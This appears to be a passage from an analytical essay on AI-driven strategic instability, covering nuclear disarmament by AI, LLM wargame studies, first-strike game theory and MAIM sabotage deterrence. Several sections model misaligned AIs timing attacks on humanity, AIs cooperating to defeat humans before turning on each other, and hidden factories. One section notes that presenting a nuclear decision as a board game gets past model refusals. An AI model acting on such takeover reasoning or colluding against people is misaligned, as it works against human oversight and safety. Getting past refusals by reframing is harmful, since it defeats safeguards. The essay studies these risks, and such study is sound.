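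### Disarming a nuclear power

A project that wanted to rule the world by force would have to deal with countries that already have nuclear weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider three ways AI might help: finding and destroying the weapons before their owner could fire them, disabling the systems that carry the order to launch, and shooting down the missiles in flight. They doubt that any of these would provide the near-certainty an attacker needs.

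Submarines are the hardest target. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise masks. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signs that people would miss, but a defender could create false signals by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one left undetected could carry as many as 200 warheads.

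Missile launchers on land are easier to find. AI is well suited to picking out a particular kind of vehicle in a huge stock of satellite images, which could greatly reduce the area that an attacker had to search. But defenders can cheaply move the launchers at night or under cloud, hide them in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build dummies. Dummies also help against missile defences, because they cost less than the interceptors needed to hit them.

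Even an attack that destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's arsenal could leave enough weapons to do enormous damage to the United States. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon was enough to act on it. Acting on it would mean firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a capability that nobody had been able to test.

The interview sometimes treats complete certainty as the standard, which is too demanding. Under the rule above, a holder needs a 100% chance of success only if waiting is as good as victory or failure is infinitely bad. A leader who expected to lose the country to a rival's superintelligence within a year might act on a much lower chance. The two researchers make a strong case that the chance of success would stay well below 100%, but that wouldn't stop every leader from acting.

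The most serious reply to them concerns speed, and Winter-Levy accepts much of it. He says the important question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods even in a fairly slow takeoff. If the United States got better at analysing satellite images, the improvement might be almost invisible from outside, so its adversaries might not realise they needed more decoys. A cyberattack might also succeed without permanently disabling a country's forces, if it delayed the order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to hunt down the remaining launchers and submarines. And AI might invent a method of detection that nobody has thought of.

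Lalwani and Winter-Levy answer that armed forces take a long time to test and adopt new technology, particularly when a mistake could mean nuclear retaliation. This is a good answer when a state's officials make the decisions, but a weaker one for an AI that already controls its own forces and doesn't have to convince a president. Even that AI couldn't test its attack on the real target, though. The argument also covers only takeovers that require disarming a nuclear power. A project that gained control of a nuclear power's government by persuasion wouldn't need to find that country's submarines, because their commanders would take orders from the project.

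### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have let language models make decisions for countries in imaginary crises. None of these models had a decisive strategic advantage, but the experiments offer some evidence about whether uncertainty makes AI systems cautious.

In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight countries for fourteen simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their choices by the need to deter others or to strike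 first. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results, and the models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move and announced what they would do. They then secretly and simultaneously chose from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and did not have to do what they had announced.

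At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of the games. This may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne counted every choice at or above that level, including two that were threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, and the game's simulated accidents turned that choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

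GPT-5.2 changed most when it had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. The decision rule predicts a change in this direction, because a player that is losing as time runs out gains nothing by waiting. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

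The models often mentioned their doubts and attacked anyway. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, escalated by threatening its opponent's cities. This is some evidence that an AI can recognise uncertainty without becoming cautious. The game encouraged boldness, though, since the more aggressive side gained territory. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. In one storyline, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The percentages are also rough, since there were only 21 games.

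In a later experiment without this uncertainty, Touchent (2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*) asked nine models to advise a country, Alpha, in the last round of a game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game immediately with no possible reply, so Alpha had something like an unconditional advantage. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often each model launched in 30 attempts in English, depending on how Alpha was doing.

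| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

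Four models launched an attack every time Alpha was far ahead, even though Alpha was going to win anyway. Claude Sonnet gave uncertainty as a reason to attack: "Launching eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk." This fits the decision rule, because if an attack is certain to succeed, even slight doubt about winning by other means makes waiting worth less than attacking.

Restraint in this experiment had to come from something other than fear of failure. With Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 English runs in which it used moral language, and in 11 of the other 17. Its launch rate fell from 40% in English to zero in Japanese, where it often wrote about the harm to people. This restraint was fragile, since telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because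 several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. An owner planning a real attack might meet the same refusal, or might get around it by also presenting the decision as a game.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. The study did not include answers from human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cautious.

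The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. A government that relied on such a model could not be sure what advice it would get. The inconsistency is also a reason to doubt that many copies of an AI would act as a single agent without coordination problems, although a more capable system might be more consistent.

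GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It launched in every English run of Touchent's study, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in fifty of its answers about escalation in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Touchent had ruled out retaliation, while Jensen and colleagues put the models in the position of real nuclear-armed states and gave no general assurance that the other side could not retaliate. The risk of retaliation may therefore explain part of the difference. But Touchent also told the models to win and described the crisis as a game, and no experiment has yet varied only the risk of retaliation.

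## How rivalry can push a holder to strike first

Ignorance about a rival gives a holder a reason to wait, but it can also be a reason to strike early. The holder in the numerical example waited because it had a 65% chance of success and needed 75%. That calculation assumed the rival would do nothing in the meantime. If the rival's hidden forces might be preparing their own attack, waiting is more dangerous than the calculation implied.

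### Reciprocal fear

Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

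A moderate fear of this kind is enough to change the holder's decision. The holder values victory at 1, waiting at 0.5 and failure at −1. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that its rival will strike first, which would be as bad as failing. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.2. By the decision rule, the holder now needs only a 60% chance of success, so it attacks if its chance is 65%.

| Fear of being struck first | Value of waiting | Chance of success needed to attack |
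|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 50% | −0.25 | 37.5% |
| 90% | −0.85 | 7.5% |

This holder would strike first once it put the chance of a rival attacking above about 13%. A rival in the same position could work that out, and would have more reason to fear an attack once the holder had passed that threshold. It seems that each side's fear should increase the other's until both attack, even if both began with only a slight suspicion.

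Schelling found, to the contrary, that two sides who calculate correctly and know the basic risks do not frighten each other in this gradual way. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20%, a plan to wait is worth 0.64 to each side and a plan to attack 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear adds nothing to the original risk until the chance reaches 50%, and just above that war is certain. A high chance on one side is enough, because the other side will attack in self-defence and the first, foreseeing this, will attack too.

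The spiral returns when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely and gives the other side a reason to do the same. Suppose each side starts with a 4% chance of attacking by mistake, and each percentage point of risk from one side adds half a point to the other's. The risk settles at 8% on each side. If each point adds nine-tenths of a point, it settles at 40%, and if each adds a full point, it keeps rising until one side attacks.

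AI projects would probably have worse warning systems than the nuclear powers. A rival that suddenly moved most of its computers to a secret task might be training a new model or preparing an attack, and the two could look the same from outside. Schelling concluded that a side can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each need a padlock on their shared vault, so that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

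Fear can also spread because neither side knows what kind of opponent it faces. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this the Hobbesian trap in *Causes of War*. Suppose that 5 of every 100 possible leaders would attack whatever the other side did. Another 10 would prefer peace but would attack if they saw a 5% risk of being attacked. That raises the risk to 15%, which leads another 25 to attack and raises the risk to 40%. At that level everyone else attacks too, although 95 of the 100 wanted peace. Here uncertainty has the opposite effect from the one ryan_b expected.

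Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four conditions under which a crisis between rational opponents stays completely stable despite an advantage to striking first. But he studied nuclear crises, in which even a successful first strike could not protect the attacker from terrible retaliation. Two holders of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would lack that deterrent, because a holder is by definition able to prevail.

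### When no peaceful division is safe

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be some way to divide it that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to agree, the political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a large advantage to striking first can make every agreement unsafe.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A gets a share *x*. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and *p*₂ its chance if B does. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. By attacking, A can expect *p*₁ − *a*, so it will keep the peace only if *x* is at least that much. B can expect 1 − *p*₂ − *b* by attacking, so it will keep the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that much. This means that *x* can be at most *p*₂ + *b*. A share that satisfies both sides exists only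 if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *a* + *b*.

The gap between A's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it is struck first must therefore not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war. The table compares a small gap with a large one, assuming war would cost each side 10% of the prize.

| | A wins 55% if first, 45% if second | A wins 90% if first, 10% if second |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 points | 80 points |
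| Combined costs | 20 points | 20 points |
| Smallest share A would accept | 45% | 80% |
| Largest share B would allow A | 55% | 20% |
| Safe divisions | Any that gives A 45 to 55% | None |

Two rivals that both have a first-strike advantage are in the right-hand column almost by definition. Peace could be safe for them only if war would be very destructive. At 90% and 10%, the combined damage would have to be at least 80% of everything at stake. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage. A cyberattack that shut down a rival's data centres but left its cities standing might do very little, so a less destructive weapon could make peace less safe.

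Even when the condition fails, both sides would be better off if they could bind themselves to an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings don't help as they do in trade, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may not live to retaliate.

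The result applies when striking first makes the attacker more likely to win. If new weapons only make total victory and total defeat more likely than a stalemate, they can make peace easier, because states that care most about surviving will find war less attractive.

Fearon doubted that an advantage to striking first had often caused wars by itself. The leaders of 1914 thought the advantage was large, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and they worried about being attacked first only late in the crisis. He thought it more plausible that such an advantage leaves fewer agreements that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle. Pre-emptive wars seem to be rare. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and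 the Six-Day War of 1967.

This record is only partly reassuring about AI. If two projects gained their advantages within weeks of each other, they would have no years of peace to show that they could live with the new weapons. Few states in Reiter's century could have hoped to rule the world by striking first, so most had less to gain from a surprise attack than a holder would.

Secrecy makes agreement harder still. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put its chance of winning at 50% if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. These estimates added up to far more than 100%, and Russia refused to compromise. Japan knew much more about both armies, but explaining its plan to correct the Russians would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI project whose advantage came from a flaw in its rival's software would have the same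 difficulty.

### More weapons on both sides

The usual argument for deterrence is that more weapons make war worse, so each side is less likely to start one. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel tested this argument in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; final version 2010), using a model in which two sides repeatedly choose between peace and attack. In the model, more weapons always help peace if both sides know exactly how much peace is worth. If their impressions of that value differ even slightly, more weapons can cause a war.

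Let *V* be the value of lasting peace, *F* the value of attacking by surprise, *W* the value of a war in which both attack at once, and *S* the value of being surprised. With full knowledge, peace is possible whenever *V* is at least as large as *F*, because neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. With slightly different impressions, two equally armed sides can keep the peace only if

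*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*.

The left side is how much better peace (*V*) is than a successful surprise attack (*W*). The right side is how much better it is to attack at the same time as the opponent (*F*) than to be caught unprepared (*S*). The risk of being caught matters because a side undecided between peace and attack must treat its opponent as about equally likely to choose either. Peace is then worth the average of *V* and *S*, and attacking is worth the average of *F* and *W*. The condition stays the same however small the differences in impressions become, so better intelligence would not be enough unless it removed the doubt completely.

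Adding weapons lowers *F*, *W* and *S*, but not equally. The invented figures below show the consequences when peace is worth 10.

| Weapons on each side | *F* | *W* | *S* | *V* − *F* | *W* − *S* | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Holds |
| Moderate | 7 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | Fails |
| Very many | −18 | −19 | −20 | 28 | 1 | Holds |

Peace would be possible in every row with full knowledge, but doubt makes it fail in the middle row, because the extra weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker. In the last row, war ruins everyone whoever starts it, so there is little point in attacking or in pre-empting an attack. More weapons on both sides therefore help peace when they make attacking worse for the attacker, and harm it when they mainly make being surprised worse. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear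 weapons could deter war between the superpowers while automatic rifles fuelled civil wars in Africa.

Weapons that disable a rival quickly and leave the attacker unharmed belong in the middle row, and many of the AI attacks that people worry about fit this description. The holder in the numerical example would also fail the test. Peace is worth 0.5 to it and launching a surprise attack is worth 0.3, a difference of 0.2. If a simultaneous attack gave each side an even chance, it would be worth 0, compared with −1 for being surprised, a difference of 1. If the rival's surprise attack succeeded only 65% of the time and the holder won otherwise, being surprised would be worth −0.3. The difference would then be 0.3, which is still larger than 0.2.

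In the model, unequal strength can also sometimes make peace safer, because a much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker side has little to gain from launching one. Peace still requires the weaker side to keep enough weapons to make conquering it unattractive, which a rival facing an unconditional advantage could not do. Two equal holders may therefore be more likely to fight than a strong project and a weaker one that could still do it serious harm.

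The condition for peace is too strict to use as a forecast. It assumes the two sides cannot negotiate, and it predicts immediate war whenever it is not met. Real rivals can talk, watch each other and delay. The direction of the effect is more credible than the exact threshold between peace and war, and it is a reason not to rely on uncertainty to keep the peace.

### Attacking while a window is open

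A holder whose chance to use its advantage is running out may also attack preventively, without expecting its rival to strike soon. It can have this motive even when both sides agree exactly about who is stronger.

Fearon argues that a leader may strike first because its challenger cannot make a binding promise about what it will share once it is stronger. Suppose a leading project and its challenger are competing for something worth 100, of which 10 comes in the first year and 90 in later years. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from next year on, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the leader attacks now, it can expect 70 − 10, or 60. If it waits, the challenger can give it all 10 of the first year's value. But next year the leader could expect only 20% of 90, less 10, from a war, so the challenger will need to offer it no more than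 8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 18 to the leader, compared with 60 for attacking now.

The leader attacks even though both sides would prefer any lasting division that gave it between 60 and 80, since the challenger can expect only 20 from war. The challenger cannot credibly promise to keep giving the leader that much after becoming the stronger side. The leader has reason to attack even if it expects no attack next year, because the peace its stronger rival would then demand would leave it worse off than fighting now.

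Shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid, as Powell (2006) also concluded. If the leader's chance fell only to 68% and stayed there, waiting could be worth about 61, and the leader would have no reason to attack. AI progress could produce a large shift within months, when a rival finishes a new model or defenders fix the flaw an attack depends on.

Historical counts suggest that preventive motives are more common than pre-emptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29% of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon's time, or about 23, were preventive or pre-emptive. The share could range from 19% to 33%, depending on how one classifies the cases. If Reiter's count is even roughly right, few of these wars can have been pre-emptive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive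 war. German leaders in 1914 did fear Russia's growing strength, but Fearon thinks they also hoped that Russia would back down, so fear of the future may only have made them more willing to risk a war.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The likelier attack is therefore by the first holder on the second project. The United States was in roughly the first holder's position after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack. But its monopoly lasted four years, while an AI monopoly might last only months, which would leave less time to reconsider an attack.

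### Weak AIs and multiplying rivals

A holder can also lose its chance to take control because new rivals keep appearing. A forum writer who doubts that AI could easily take over the world has built a simple model of this case, in which every AI wants complete control and no two AIs have compatible goals. Even a new version of the same software would be an enemy, since its developers might have changed its goals. An AI that waits becomes more capable, but it also has more opponents to defeat after humanity.

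The model multiplies an AI's chance of overpowering humanity by its chance of then defeating the other AIs. If there are *N* equally strong AIs, its chance of defeating the others is 1/*N*. In the table, the first AI's chance against humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of AIs grows by half each year. For the second AI, the chance against humanity grows by half each year while the number of AIs doubles. These growth rates are only illustrative.

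| Years waited | Overall chance if the AI grows faster | Overall chance if its rivals multiply faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The first AI should wait about seven years, until it is sure of defeating humanity, and then attack at once. The second should attack immediately, despite its 99% chance of failing, because its prospects only get worse. This is true whatever its starting chance. The writer calls this the kamikaze scenario and expects it to produce a stream of failed attacks, which would at least warn people of the danger.

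A riskier plan can also be better if it is ready sooner. Suppose the first AI had another plan that would be ready after three years but had only a 50% chance of defeating humanity. There would be about 3.4 AIs by then, so the first AI's overall chance of success would be about 15%, more than twice its chance if it waited for a plan that was certain to work.

An AI that attacks with a 1% chance of winning does not have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so most of these early attackers would not be holders. The faster-growing AI eventually gains a DSA, and in the model it uses its advantage as soon as it stops growing. Neither AI would leave a chance to attack unused, as ryan_b supposed.

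The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that only complete control is worth having. Under the decision rule, an AI attacks with a 1% chance of success only if it places almost no value on waiting and loses almost nothing by failing. An AI that would be content to keep operating, or to have a share of the world's resources, could do much better by waiting. The conclusion also depends on all the AIs being equally strong. A few might be far ahead of the rest, and thousands of weaker rivals would hardly affect their plans. Each AI would also have to worry about the others joining forces against whichever one seemed closest to winning.

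The writer also considers whether two AIs might cooperate until they had defeated humanity, and gives the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is AI A's payoff and the second is AI B's.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

The writer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays the other. That is correct for these numbers. If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting, and if B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. But attacking a waiting partner gains only one point. If the attacker also lost 2 points, perhaps through damaged computers or lost access to the partner's research, A would get 49 by attacking a waiting partner and 50 by waiting too. Mutual waiting would then be stable,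 because neither AI could gain by being the only one to attack.

Mutual attack would be stable too, since an AI whose partner attacks gets 18 points by attacking and only 10 by waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to protect itself if the other does not. When attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by 2 points, A should wait only if it thinks B is less than about 11% likely to attack. The game also fails the test in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, because waiting is only 1 point better than attacking if the partner waits, but 8 points worse if the partner attacks. The reduction would have to be more than 5.5 points for the game to pass the test, and more than 10 for an AI to be better off waiting whatever its partner did.

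Talking may not solve the problem as easily for these AIs as Fearon thought it would for two states in a pure stag hunt. An AI that intended to attack would get 49 instead of 18 if its partner waited, so it would promise peace as readily as an honest one. The partner would therefore learn little from a promise unless it could check what the other AI was doing.

### Several AGIs under human control

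People could face the same pressure even if their AI systems were perfectly obedient. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes developers learn to build AGI that reliably follows orders. He argues that in a fairly slow takeoff, the first project will find it hard or dangerous to stop everyone else from building AGI, and its owners may not dare to try. More and more people will then control systems that can improve themselves, and sooner or later somebody will order one to hide, build factories, design new weapons and take over.

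Herd describes the result as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, played only once, in which the first to attack probably wins. The most ruthless owner would have an advantage, because owners who hoped for peace would wait longer. Herd thinks the world might survive for a while if only a handful of governments controlled such systems, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to cooperate.

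One reply to Herd was that two of his premises conflict. If the first attack wins, the first project should be able to stop its competitors, and if it cannot stop them, a later attacker should not be able to either. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people running the first project might put it off until someone worse was ready to attempt it. But if attacking is that difficult and bloody, a peaceful division is also easier to reach, by Fearon's condition.

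Another commenter denied that attackers generally have such an advantage, and thought that biotechnology came closest to Herd's description. Others expected obedient AIs to warn their owners if a race to attack would end in disaster. Good advice would help owners who wanted to avoid war, but it would not solve the problem of trust. If a project's chance of survival depended on moving first, its AI might correctly advise it to attack.

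Having more rivals raises a holder's fear of being attacked but can also lower its chance of a successful first strike, which the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma obscures. Suppose the holder in the numerical example has three rivals, each with an independent 5% chance of attacking it. The chance that at least one attacks is about 14%, just enough to make the holder strike first if its strike has a 65% chance of success. But it must now find the hidden forces of three rivals instead of one. If it has an 80% chance of doing so for each, and the other two conditions are still 90% likely, its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 41%. It therefore waits, and would strike only if it put the chance of being attacked at about 45% or higher. More rivals make a first strike more attractive only if one attack can disable most of them.

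Rivals are also more likely to notice the preparations. If a secret factory had a 10% chance of discovery each month, it would have only a 28% chance of staying secret for a year, and every additional project watching for it would lower that chance. Herd suggests that an AI could build underground, or far from Earth if necessary. That might hide a finished factory, but the AI would first have to move machines and materials there through places its rivals could watch. A project whose attack needed only software would not have this problem.

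After the discussion, Herd concluded that the danger would be obvious enough to make the first groups with AGI act before many others had it, even if acting was risky. He hoped that they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AI and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. The groups they stopped might still see this as a preventive attack by the first holder, the kind that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely. If it succeeded, several projects would never hold the advantage at once, because the first would have stopped the others before they could gain it.

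## Sabotage, deterrence and agreement between near-equal holders

A project that fears its rival can wait, attack, threaten to disable the rival's AI before that AI becomes decisive, or agree with the rival on limits that each can check. The AI systems might also make bargains of their own, which their owners might not like or know about.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to gain superintelligence alone, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and escalating as far as strikes on data centres if milder measures fail. A state that expects this has less reason to try. They thought the great powers were already more or less in this position and that governments should make it more stable.

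The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), but a state under MAIM acts before its rival's AI is strong enough to be dangerous, rather than retaliating after an attack, so it does not need a second-strike capability. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. The paper calls such sabotage pre-emptive, but it is preventive in the sense used here, since the saboteur fears what the rival will become. The sabotage has to happen before the rival gains an unconditional advantage, because afterwards it would fail.

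Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That example now looks weaker, because American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain the programme away had not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

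Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument for deterrence into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does attack, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%.

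| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The third outcome is the most dangerous, and its probability is about one in six on Delaney's figures. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, but the attacks in the third outcome also cause that much delay, so the total chance of such a delay is about 42%.

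Delaney adds that the gap between the two countries matters more than who is ahead, and that China would probably be safe if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Near-equals would then have little reason to sabotage each other. This is right if each could survive the other's attack. If both had first-strike advantages, a project one week behind could be as exposed as one a year behind, and each would have a reason to sabotage the other.

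### What the threat depends on

A state has to see its rival's progress in time to stop it. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says a key assumption is that outsiders can watch for some level of capability and stop a project from passing it. David Abecassis of MIRI thought that once AI systems took over AI research, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, raises the related worry that rivals will see too little and be surprised by a sudden advance. Spies can steal a company's research plans and still not know what the finished system will be able to do. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence,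 so the Chinese government might have good information and dismiss it.

The two sides also need some shared idea of what would provoke sabotage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with MAD, in which a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line for MAIM. But a company can automate its research gradually, so a rival would have trouble deciding when it had gone too far. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that AI already wrote huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither had fully automated its research.

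Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. Rivals can also use mild sabotage to warn a project that it is close to the line. This reply is reasonable if rivals have years to learn each other's limits, but weaker if the whole contest takes months.

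To deter a state, sabotage must also leave it worse off than stopping would. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage has a 90% chance of working. If sabotage also leaves the victim with 0, racing is worth 0.1 on average and the threat fails. If the victim loses a further *c*, racing is worth 0.1 − 0.9*c*, so any *c* above about 0.11 deters it. The loss from wasted data centres or a few years of delay might easily be that large.

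The threat is much weaker if the state that stops expects its rival to continue and win. If stopping is then worth −1, the additional loss has to exceed 1.22, eleven times the earlier figure. A saboteur therefore needs to offer restraint as well as threaten harm. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown, since a government frightened enough to attack data centres would be frightened of superintelligence in general.

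Today's largest AI projects are easy targets because they need enormous data centres and scarce chips. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. A state could spread its computing over many sites or move it underground, but this would take time and money. MAIM oddly implies that states should leave their projects somewhat exposed. Delaney's list of policies that would suit MAIM's supporters includes building data centres far from cities and not adopting the strictest cybersecurity. Weak security would let rivals see more, but it would also make the AI easier to steal, and each theft could create another holder.

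The last condition is that the fighting stays limited. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over harmless-looking activity in the other's data centres. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Covert sabotage is also dangerous, because a government that did not know its systems had been compromised might enter a crisis overestimating its strength.

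In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that the message never reaches everyone. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, since better chips and methods will let smaller projects do what only huge ones can do now. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can set up an arrangement they can verify, and they say that most of the dangers their critics describe come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, but it is less clear that announcing the policy would make states more careful about it.

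### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it would be a mistake for the United States to race to superintelligence, even if the assumptions of those who favor racing are correct. They assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. A project of that size is very unlikely to stay secret. And if China thinks it could win, American victory is far from certain.

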